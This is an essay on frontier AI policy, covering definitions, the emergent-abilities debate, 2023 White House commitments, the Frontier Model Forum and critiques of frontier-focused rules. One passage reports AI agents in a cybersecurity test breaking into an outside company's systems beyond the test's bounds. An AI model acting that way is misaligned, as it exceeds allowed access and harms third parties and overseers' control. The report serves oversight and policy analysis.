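Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition was too vague for a law. In an appendix, they set two requirements for a better one. It should cover only models that there is good reason to believe are dangerous, and developers should be able to tell before training whether a planned model falls under it. These requirements conflict, because the best evidence of danger comes from testing a finished model. They considered several options and found none fully satisfying.

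One option was to have an expert regulator keep a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it as technology changed. This stays closest to the purpose of the rules but, like Altman's capability threshold, is hard to apply before training. The list could also become outdated or grow to cover far more than Congress intended. Congress could limit that growth by requiring the regulator to weigh the scale and probability of the harm, but experts would find these very hard to estimate and would disagree about them.

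Another option was a compute threshold for foundation models, such as 10^26 FLOP, the number later used in the executive order. A compute threshold is simple and objective, and a company can apply it before training. Its main drawback, as Altman had told the Senate, is that better algorithms do more with the same compute. The paper suggested using a formula to lower the threshold over time, much as some laws adjust sums of money for inflation. It also described a loophole in which a company publishes the weights of a model just below the threshold and somebody else trains it further, past the threshold. Light rules on publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold might close this loophole.

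A regulator could also compare new models with ones that testers had already found safe. Models expected to perform worse than one with no dangerous capabilities probably have none either, so the rules could apply only to those expected to perform better. The set of covered models would shrink as testers cleared stronger ones. But it is hard to predict which models will be better. A new model might use less compute than the safe one but have better data or a more efficient algorithm, and its developer would probably want to keep those details secret. If the regulator could not tell a trivial change from an important one, any difference might be a reason for concern.

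Some of the paper's 24 authors preferred a definition that left out danger. They would define frontier development as work aimed at new and broad AI capabilities, such as training models with more compute than any system already deployed. A regulator could apply this definition without first deciding how dangerous a model might be. But the definition is relative, with the same weakness as Shevlane and colleagues', and it would also cover harmless new models.

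### The dispute over sudden abilities

The paper's most contested premise is that specific abilities can appear suddenly. It came largely from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, until scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10^23 FLOP.

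Experts also guessed wrong about a test called Word in Context, in which a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and researchers at OpenAI suspected that the model's design or training method was to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. A forecaster extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted that scaling would not help.

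Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that such jumps come mostly from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a test gives credit only when every token of an answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the tokens are independent of one another, then its chance of getting a whole answer of L tokens right is:

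accuracy ≈ p^L

For an answer of ten tokens:

- p = 0.5 gives 0.5^10 ≈ 0.001
- p = 0.9 gives 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35
- p = 0.99 gives 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

As the model's accuracy on single tokens improves steadily from 50% to 90% to 99%, its success rate on whole answers goes from one in a thousand to about one in three and then to nine in ten. At 50%, it would have about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it lacked the ability entirely. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo admit that tokens in a real answer are not independent, but the curves from their formula look much like the published ones.

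"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. Under the original strict scoring, even the smallest models did better than chance when tested on many more questions. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model ranks the correct option first. Choosing a score with a sharp cutoff also produced sudden "abilities" in small image-processing networks.

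In an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. The paper itself concludes more cautiously that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and leaves open whether large models can have truly emergent ones. Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress. On six tasks with sudden jumps, they found that loss improved even at small model sizes, where scores were still flat, but they could not use this to predict when a jump would come.

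Anderljung and colleagues replied to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo in a second appendix. They wrote that the all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters, because people care whether a self-driving car crashes and whether the answer to a math problem is correct. They added that even if some smooth measure could predict that result, people may not know beforehand which one to use. One wrong answer to a math problem might be close to the right number, while another might come from a single mistaken step in a sound method. It isn't clear which answer is less wrong, and the choice would change the forecast.

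The first point is convincing for dangerous abilities. If making a weapon takes ten steps and all of them must succeed, the arithmetic is the same as for the ten tokens. A model whose success rate on each step rises from 90% to 99% goes from usually failing at the whole task to usually succeeding. Under Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's explanation, that change would still be sudden for the public, but someone who had measured the separate steps might have seen it coming. The disagreement is then about whether testers can find the right measure in time.

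Later research suggests that this is difficult. One paper by the same lead author, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests. On one science test, the correlation between training compute and the probability a model gave to the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers compared the correct answer only with the other options, as a multiple-choice test does, that share fell to 40%. The score depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option, which changes with scale in ways that are hard to predict, and smoother scoring did not solve this problem.

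Chance also affects whether and when a model gains an ability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models of the same size from different random starting points and found that on some tasks a few runs succeeded while the others failed. When the share of successful runs rises with model size, performance can jump sharply, even under smooth scoring. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed this process during training in models of five sizes, with ten runs of each. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply, at a different time in each run and earlier on average in larger models. The models were tiny, with at most 410 million parameters, and the tasks were simple, so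 the result may not apply to something as complicated as designing a weapon.

Forecasts of broader performance have worked better. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average success on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, though some individual problems did not follow the trend. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study in which only a minority of scaling laws for specific tests remained reliable when researchers extended them to larger models.

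The premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Developers can often forecast average performance, but they cannot yet reliably forecast a particular ability. There is also a case for testing even if abilities improve smoothly rather than in sudden jumps, because a developer can still be surprised by an ability it never thought to measure.

### Dangerous capabilities since 2023

By 2025, developers and government testers had begun to report abilities much like the ones that Anderljung and colleagues had found missing in 2023.

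Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give people significant help with biological weapons. The company released it in 2025 under stricter safeguards, which its policy calls ASL-3, according to a summary of the model's *System card*, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. AISI's tests supported this concern. In 2024, a model beat biology PhD holders on AISI's question set for the first time, and AISI has since described leading models as far beyond that level. By December 2025, models also did better than PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment had failed. However, such tests measure knowledge and planning, and do not show that a beginner could do the laboratory work.

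In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help produce known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. It calls this judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. This is close to the first item on Anderljung and colleagues' list, but that item describes a non-expert making a new weapon. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise make such weapons. A definition based on danger can therefore treat the two models differently even though the same company released both.

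The change in cyber abilities is clearer. The law firm CMS reported that models completed 9% of apprentice-level tasks in AISI's tests in late 2023 and 50% in 2025. In 2025 they also began to complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the tasks models can finish alone. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

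OpenAI classes models by danger under a policy that it calls the Preparedness Framework. It released the first model that it treated as "High" in cyber ability in February 2026. On September 1, it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the top level, "Critical". A model qualifies if it can do either of these things:

- find unknown security flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks that exploit them, with no human help
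- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal

In tests by experts, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. In another test, it found and used two previously unknown flaws. These results fit Anderljung and colleagues' description of unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities, although OpenAI based its conclusion on tests, not on any catastrophic attack.

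OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied Astra's release two days later. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first and added monitoring for everyone else. The 2023 paper had proposed roughly this approach for a model with both severe risks and safe uses.

These developments were only partly unexpected. OpenAI knew what to test because its framework, published in December 2023, already listed cyber and biological abilities among the dangers to watch for. The timing was harder to foresee. When OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out "Critical" abilities in its new model, it said it had reached that conclusion only the night before. Anthropic's experience also supports the decision to concentrate on general-purpose models, because the company did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and attributes whatever skill the model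 has in them mainly to general improvement.

Some dangers arose without misuse. In 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. Rules that applied only when a model was released to the public would not have covered that test.

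## July to September 2023: which companies were treated as frontier developers

Anderljung and colleagues had defined frontier AI by its dangers and did not specify which companies would build it. On July 21, 2023, two weeks after their paper appeared, the White House announced safety pledges from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of the seven founded an industry group for frontier models a few days later, and in September eight more companies signed a second version of the pledges. None of the three lists came with a clear explanation of why each company was on it.

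### The July commitments

The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains eight promises. The companies said they would:

- have their own staff and outside experts look for dangers in new models, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, the ability to self-replicate, and bias
- share information about risks with one another and with governments
- protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from untrustworthy employees
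- reward outsiders who report flaws
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, though not text
- publish reports on the abilities, limits and test results of major new models
- do research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The pledges were voluntary and carried no penalties. The White House called them a first step toward binding rules, and the companies intended to keep the pledges until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect.

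A clause at the top of the text limits any promise that mentions particular models to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause's examples of that frontier are GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The limit applies to five of the eight promises, those on testing, model weights, rewards for reporting flaws, marking content and public reports. The other three concern the company as a whole.

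The five promises therefore did not cover any model on the market in July 2023. OpenAI did not have to publish a new report on GPT-4 or mark the images that DALL-E 2 produced. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, pointed out in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that new models would also be exempt if they were no better than GPT-4. Narrow systems seemed to be exempt too. Fist thought they also needed regulation, but that collecting pledges from every company able to build them would be nearly impossible because there were so many.

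The word "current" makes it unclear which later models are covered. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold stays at the level of GPT-4, and the promises cover more models every year. If it refers to the day a new model comes out, the threshold rises as models improve, and a company that is always in second place could release one model after another without any being covered. The clause also has no test for "overall more powerful". A model may write better code than GPT-4 but be worse at translation, and the company is left to decide whether such a model counts.

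Even for a covered model, the promises deal more with testing and disclosure than with the decision to release. Ee and O'Brien of the research organization GovAI noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies did not explain how test results would affect that decision. A company could find a serious danger, report it publicly and still release the model.

### The Frontier Model Forum

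On July 26, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the four companies that attended the May 4 White House meeting, launched the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum was one way to keep their pledge to set up or join a body for sharing safety standards. The founders planned to fund safety research, identify good practices and share information with governments.

Anthropic and the other founders of the Frontier Model Forum defined frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" (Anthropic, 2023). An organization could join if it developed and deployed such models, showed a strong commitment to their safety and was willing to contribute to the Forum's work.

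Read literally, this definition excludes every existing model, since none can be better than the best of them. The founders presumably meant companies trying to build the next leading model. Even on that reading, Microsoft was an odd fit, because its Bing chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The definition also leaves out danger. "Frontier AI Regulation", which employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had helped write, made danger the central test. Less than three weeks later, their companies chose a definition based only on how a model compares with existing ones.

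Amazon, Meta and Inflection had signed the pledges but were not among the founders. Ee and O'Brien thought it unclear whether they would join.

### The September commitments

On September 12, the White House announced that eight more companies had made commitments: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The promises were nearly the same as those of the earlier signers, but the scope clause had changed and no longer mentioned GPT-4. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, promises about particular models apply only to new models that are more powerful overall than the signer's own best model so far.

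The White House did not explain the change in its announcement, but the July clause would have meant little for these companies. None of them had made any of the five models it listed. Cohere, for instance, could have improved its language models for years without overtaking OpenAI, in which case its promises about testing and reporting would never have taken effect.

A made-up example shows how the two clauses differ. Suppose every model has a single score for overall power, the best model on the market scores 100, and a smaller company's best model scores 60.

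| New model | July clause | September clause |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's next model, scoring 110 | Covered | Covered |
| The leader's cheaper model, scoring 90 | Not covered | Not covered |
| The smaller company's next model, scoring 75 | Not covered | Covered |
| The smaller company's cheaper model, scoring 50 | Not covered | Not covered |

The September clause covers the smaller company's model with a score of 75 but would not cover the leader's model with a score of 90, although the leader's model is more capable and probably more dangerous. The clause makes sense as a way to get each company to check its own advances, when its staff know least about what a new model can do, but it is a poor way to find the most dangerous models in the industry.

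Other changes in the September text also suited a more mixed group of companies. The text recognizes that companies' responsibilities depend on their role in developing AI. It asks them to test for particular dangers only where these are relevant to a model's abilities and use, so a company would not have to check whether its image editor can copy itself onto other computers.

### What each company was listed for

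The table sets the lists side by side, along with what each company was known for in AI at the time.

| Company | May 4 meeting | July 21 pledges | July 26 Forum | September 12 pledges | Known in 2023 for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | | GPT-4 and ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Claude 2 |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | | PaLM 2, its own AI chips |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Bing chatbot, computing for OpenAI |
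| Amazon | | Yes | | | Cloud computing, Titan models |
| Meta | | Yes | | | Llama 2 |
| Inflection | | Yes | | | Pi, a personal chatbot |
| Adobe | | | | Yes | Image and design software |
| Cohere | | | | Yes | Language models for businesses |
| IBM | | | | Yes | AI software for businesses |
| Nvidia | | | | Yes | AI chips |
| Palantir | | | | Yes | Data analysis for governments and companies |
| Salesforce | | | | Yes | Software for managing customers |
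| Scale AI | | | | Yes | Labeled training data |
| Stability AI | | | | Yes | Stable Diffusion, an image generator |

The White House described both groups of signers in much the same words. It called the July signers "seven leading AI companies", and its September announcement referred to "eight leading AI companies", without specifying in either case what they were leading in.

The ability to build a frontier model best explains which companies were included in July. Fist wrote that the seven companies included most of those with the expertise and supercomputers needed to reach the current frontier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had leading models, and Amazon and Meta had the money and hardware to try to build them. Microsoft also fits this explanation, even though it depended on OpenAI's model. In May, by contrast, an official had emphasized consumer products.

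The September list does not fit this explanation. Cohere, IBM and Stability AI trained their own general-purpose or image models. Nvidia made the chips that most other developers needed, and Scale AI supplied data. Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce were included mainly as sellers of software that contained AI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticized the White House for asking the same things of companies with such different businesses. For example, a promise to guard model weights makes little sense for a company that mostly does not develop models. The paper recommended separate commitments for each stage of the supply chain.

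Only the May and July lists can therefore be used as lists of frontier developers, and the July list only if the term includes any company that had a realistic chance of building a frontier model.

### Meta and Llama 2

Whether Meta appeared on these lists depended on the criterion used. The White House left it out in May but included it in July. In the week of the July pledges, Meta released Llama 2, a language model whose weights anyone could download. The company had shown that it could train large models and would spend heavily on them.

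The pledges did not cover Llama 2. Fist described GPT-4 as the best general-purpose system at the time, so Llama 2 could not have been above the industry frontier. If Meta's next model had been better than Llama 2 but weaker than GPT-4, it would also have been exempt under the clause Meta signed, though the September wording would have covered it.

The promises would have covered a future Llama that beat GPT-4, and Meta would have had to test it, report on it and guard its weights before release. Meta could then have published the weights, because the promise to protect them applied only to unreleased ones. The White House's summary added that companies should release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Paul Scharre, the executive vice president of CNAS, called this line "a gaping hole". Within a day of Llama 2's release, someone had put a version without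 its safeguards online, and no promise about testing or monitoring could apply to that copy.

The promise to reward people who report flaws also works differently for an open-weight model. When a user finds a flaw in GPT-4, OpenAI can fix it for everyone at once. Users of Llama 2 have to update their own copies, so a badly handled report might mainly help attackers, as Michael Depp of CNAS noted.

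Meta was therefore a frontier developer in July 2023 if the test was the ability to train a very large model, but not if it was having the best model or the leading chatbot. No company yet had a frontier model under the danger-based definition in "Frontier AI Regulation". But Meta's practice of publishing weights was very relevant to the paper's argument about how fast dangerous abilities could spread, and neither the pledges nor the Forum's definition accounted for that practice.

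### How the group changed after 2023

Inflection was the first of the seven to fall behind. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and Inflection stopped competing to build the largest models. It still signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a new set of pledges, at an international summit in Seoul that May. The signers reported in Mobile Marketing Magazine's *AI leaders pledge responsible tech development* (2024) also included xAI, which Elon Musk had founded in 2023, and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Neither company had been on any of the 2023 lists, and both later became important.

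On May 20, 2024, the Frontier Model Forum announced that Amazon and Meta were joining its four founders. By September of that year, it was also using a broader definition of a frontier model. The Forum's *Our mission* defines one as a general-purpose model that outperforms, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests for high-risk abilities, every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

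The newer definition solves the problem with the 2023 one by comparing a new model with those that were already in wide use a year earlier. In December 2026, for example, a new model would have to beat the best of the models that were in wide use in December 2025. Several companies can do that at the same time, and a model stays on the frontier for a while after a competitor overtakes it. The Forum says it chose a definition wider than the current state of the art so that more organizations could contribute to its work.

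The conditions for members changed too. In 2023, a member had to develop and deploy frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires the expertise and resources to "develop or deploy at scale" such models, a condition that a company mainly selling products built on another developer's model could meet. The safety conditions became more specific. A member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for assessing those risks, and have review processes that could delay or suspend a release. It must also help fund the Forum for at least three years.

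*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar one-year limit but defines developers more narrowly. A frontier model is one whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A frontier developer either trains such models from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do, by training it further or adding a major feature such as the use of software tools. A company that only sells products based on someone else's model does not count. The paper defines the frontier by capability rather than computing power or spending because capability is more closely related to risk.

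#### xAI and the Chinese developers

A one-year limit is generous in such a fast-moving field. AISI estimated in December 2025 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading models, which would put them within both definitions. Many of the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies, but no Chinese company belongs to the Forum.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded eight developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta, and the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. It did not grade Amazon or Microsoft, both Forum members. The grades are for safety practices, not model quality, but they show a similar division between leaders and followers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower.

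METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers that have published a policy for managing severe risks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list includes all six Forum members, xAI and five others. Only Cohere and Nvidia are on it from the eight companies that signed in September 2023. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on it.

xAI has since become part of Musk's company SpaceX. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*, reported that it planned a new model with Cursor, a maker of programming tools, to compete with the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By October it was selling its Grok models under the name SpaceX Super Intelligence, as in SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026).

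#### The leaders in late 2026

Three of the four companies that went to the White House in May 2023 now have the strongest public models. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third.

The Forum is larger than this group but has not added newer competitors. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). The news list in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* shows no new member since May 2024. A company with a very capable model may not be a member, because membership is voluntary and also depends on the company's safety record and willingness to pay.

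The three leaders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, may soon have a smaller group of their own. Citing The Information, Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they hope to launch a self-regulating body by early 2027. It would be modeled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms police themselves. The new body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not get enough support within the Trump administration. Nobody has yet said what enforcement powers the body would have.

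### Whether the signers kept their promises

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the White House commitments. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

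The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had also had the least time.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's business better. Signing early does not seem to have been enough by itself, since Inflection, the only one of the first seven that never joined the Forum, scored 37%, below the September average. The six Forum members had the six highest scores. Part of their advantage comes from the scoring method, because membership was the main evidence for one of the questions about sharing information.

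Scores varied more from promise to promise than the averages suggest. Every company described its models' abilities, which also helps to promote them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the dangers named in the text. They were also the only two to show that they shared nonpublic information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding people who report flaws.

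Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and none got more than two out of three points. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is possible given these scores.

These scores measure public evidence of what the companies did, so a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did. Only the promise about public reports required the companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full marks for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them had no model that produced either.

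The scope clauses make it even harder to say who broke a promise. Wang and colleagues judged each company by its best-known model at the end of 2024. The July signers' promises about particular models applied only to models above the industry frontier, and several of the models examined may not have been. A company could therefore score badly on testing without having broken a promise. The study also cannot show how much the pledges changed what companies did, since OpenAI and others had tested their models before signing. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments include a public progress report, for instance after six months.

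In July 2023, the companies promised to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities and ways around safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), its members signed an agreement to do this in March 2025, twenty months later. The Forum also supports a $12 million research fund, with money from its four founders and several philanthropists. That is less than a third of what Cottier and colleagues estimate OpenAI spent on GPT-4's training run alone. Among other things, the fund paid for a test of whether models can help with laboratory work on viruses. Developers and government testers can now use the test.

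By 2026, the main companies had moved from the White House pledges to their own published safety policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all expanded theirs as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. It said the policies still "have weak teeth" because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who has the power to decide.

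## 2023 and after: objections to concentrating on the most capable systems

By September 2023, the White House, several large AI companies and a group of well-known researchers were treating the most capable models separately from other AI. Many people thought this was a mistake. Some were more worried about ordinary systems. Others thought that rules for the most capable models would protect the companies that had proposed them, or make it impossible to publish powerful models openly. IBM and several critics wanted the law to regulate how people use AI, not the models themselves.

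### Harms from ordinary systems

An AI system does not have to be a frontier model to contribute to a wrongful arrest or the unfair rejection of a tenant. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, and routine discrimination in housing and criminal justice as dangers of products already on the market. It called for regulation based on research into such harms.

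The complaint grew louder before the British government's AI Safety Summit, which was held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, and focused mainly on frontier AI. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the term, quotes several critics. Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who was due to take part in the summit, wrote that the government had let the industry set the agenda and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor at the University of Sheffield, said that systems used in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance had proved inaccurate and prejudiced against people of color, women and people with disabilities. Sharkey thought looking for risks that might never exist distracted from these problems. The Institute for the Future of Work planned a separate event on how AI was already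 changing people's jobs.

In *AI Safety Summit*, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch argued that the people who get a government's attention also get influence over what it does, though it had no objection to studying new risks as such.

Hardly anyone disputed that ordinary systems do a great deal of harm. Anderljung and colleagues had left such harms out of their definition of frontier AI and called for other rules to address them urgently. It is harder to show that attention to frontier models leaves less for everything else. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, selected from 233 search results. They found many bold claims with little support, a lot of speculation about machines with minds of their own, and little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They concluded that such speculation hinders regulation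 of existing harms, but they assessed the quality of the papers and did not measure what legislators would otherwise have done. The case for frontier rules also rests heavily on weapons and cyberattacks, which do not require an AI that escapes human control.

In 2023 the White House addressed bias and privacy as well as dangerous capabilities. It asked the companies at its May meeting to follow the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and the July pledges included research on bias and privacy. Those measures were weak, but so were the ones on dangerous capabilities. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that wanted the summit to cover every kind of AI, wrote that dealing with both "need not be a zero-sum game", because testing before release and clearer accountability help with many risks at once. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) objects to the usual labels, such as calling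 bias and discrimination short-term problems when both will be around for the foreseeable future.

There are also positive reasons to start at the frontier. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper, argues that society is least prepared for what the newest models can do, so safeguards are most useful there. The government can monitor a few firms without hiring a large new staff, and other companies are likely to copy the leaders' practices. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, defended acting ahead of harm in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, provided that people consider only futures they can understand reasonably well from what they already know about AI and society. This condition would probably allow planning for the next model's cyberattacks but exclude some of the speculation that Bareis and colleagues criticize.

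Stilgoe's phrase "mostly imaginary" has been out of date for cyberattacks at least since OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", though human extinction is still only a forecast. In the AlgorithmWatch position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) put the objection more moderately. They take long-term risks seriously but think arguments about superintelligence weaken the governance of AI.

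Part of the disagreement is about values, so no amount of testing would resolve it. A government has to decide how much money to spend on preventing a disaster that may never happen rather than on helping people whom a faulty system is harming now.

### Objections to the word "frontier"

Some critics disliked the term "frontier" as well as the priorities. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argued that people should reject "so-called 'frontier AI'" because the word does harm. Sanders and Schneier (2024), in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, wrote that throughout American history the idea of land up for grabs had given people permission to conquer and exploit, and that it could do the same for AI.

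Making Science Public found the phrase "frontier AI" in Chinese news reports from 2018, where it meant advanced research and did not suggest danger, although Stilgoe thought that OpenAI had coined it. "Frontier AI Regulation" gave the phrase the sense of a threat to public safety in July 2023. By September, the British government had adopted a definition based on danger and changed the name of its Foundation Model Taskforce, announced in April, to the Frontier AI Taskforce.

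In the talk *Bigger, Better, and Shinier*, Jernite (2026), a senior employee of Hugging Face, complained that the word "frontier" suggests a single line of progress on which bigger is always better. Developers also compete to make models cheaper to train, faster, more open or small enough to run on a phone. Jernite's examples include a model from the Chinese company Weibo that performs about as well as Claude 4 in math and coding with 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3. Hugging Face distributes open models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, much as OpenAI has in the opposite one.

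*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* defends "frontier AI" as very helpful when the subject is the most advanced current models, but warns that AI governance should not be limited to them. Dropping the term would settle little in law, since the October 2023 executive order used "dual-use foundation model" instead and still singled out the largest models.

### Competition and regulatory capture

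Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Critics had reasons to suspect it in 2023, because Altman had proposed a license for his own industry and the leading companies were helping to define the frontier.

Four days after "Frontier AI Regulation" came out, Jeremy Howard of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai published a long reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He pointed out that many of the original paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, or to organizations that those companies' investors funded. He quoted Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who asked readers to imagine the head of JPMorgan telling Congress that finance is too complex for lawmakers and that banks should decide for themselves how to prevent money laundering.

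A month earlier, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) had argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. The license holders would then have even more influence on policy, since they could dismiss their critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan also saw a danger in everyone depending on the same few models. If many employers used one model to screen applicants, for example, a person it rated badly could be rejected by all of them. An attacker who found a flaw in a widely used model could exploit thousands of apps built on it.

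Supporters usually reply that a high threshold exempts small developers. For example, a startup that builds a legal research tool on somebody else's model would not have to apply for a license.

This answers the worry about small companies but not Howard's. He wrote that a challenger would need permission before building a model as good as the best existing ones. A threshold at that level takes effect just when a challenger might begin to threaten the leaders. An agency's power to refuse or delay is a bigger problem than cost, since a company that can spend $100 million on a training run can also pay for safety tests and lawyers. A company that waited six months for approval could fall well behind its competitors.

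Supporters of frontier rules conceded some of this in 2023. Altman saw some danger in concentration. Anderljung and colleagues had doubts about licensing the models of that year and admitted that regulation could backfire if it drove companies to countries with lighter rules. They therefore wanted to begin with standards and reporting. A reporting duty costs companies money, but it does not give an agency, or companies close to it, the power to keep a newcomer out.

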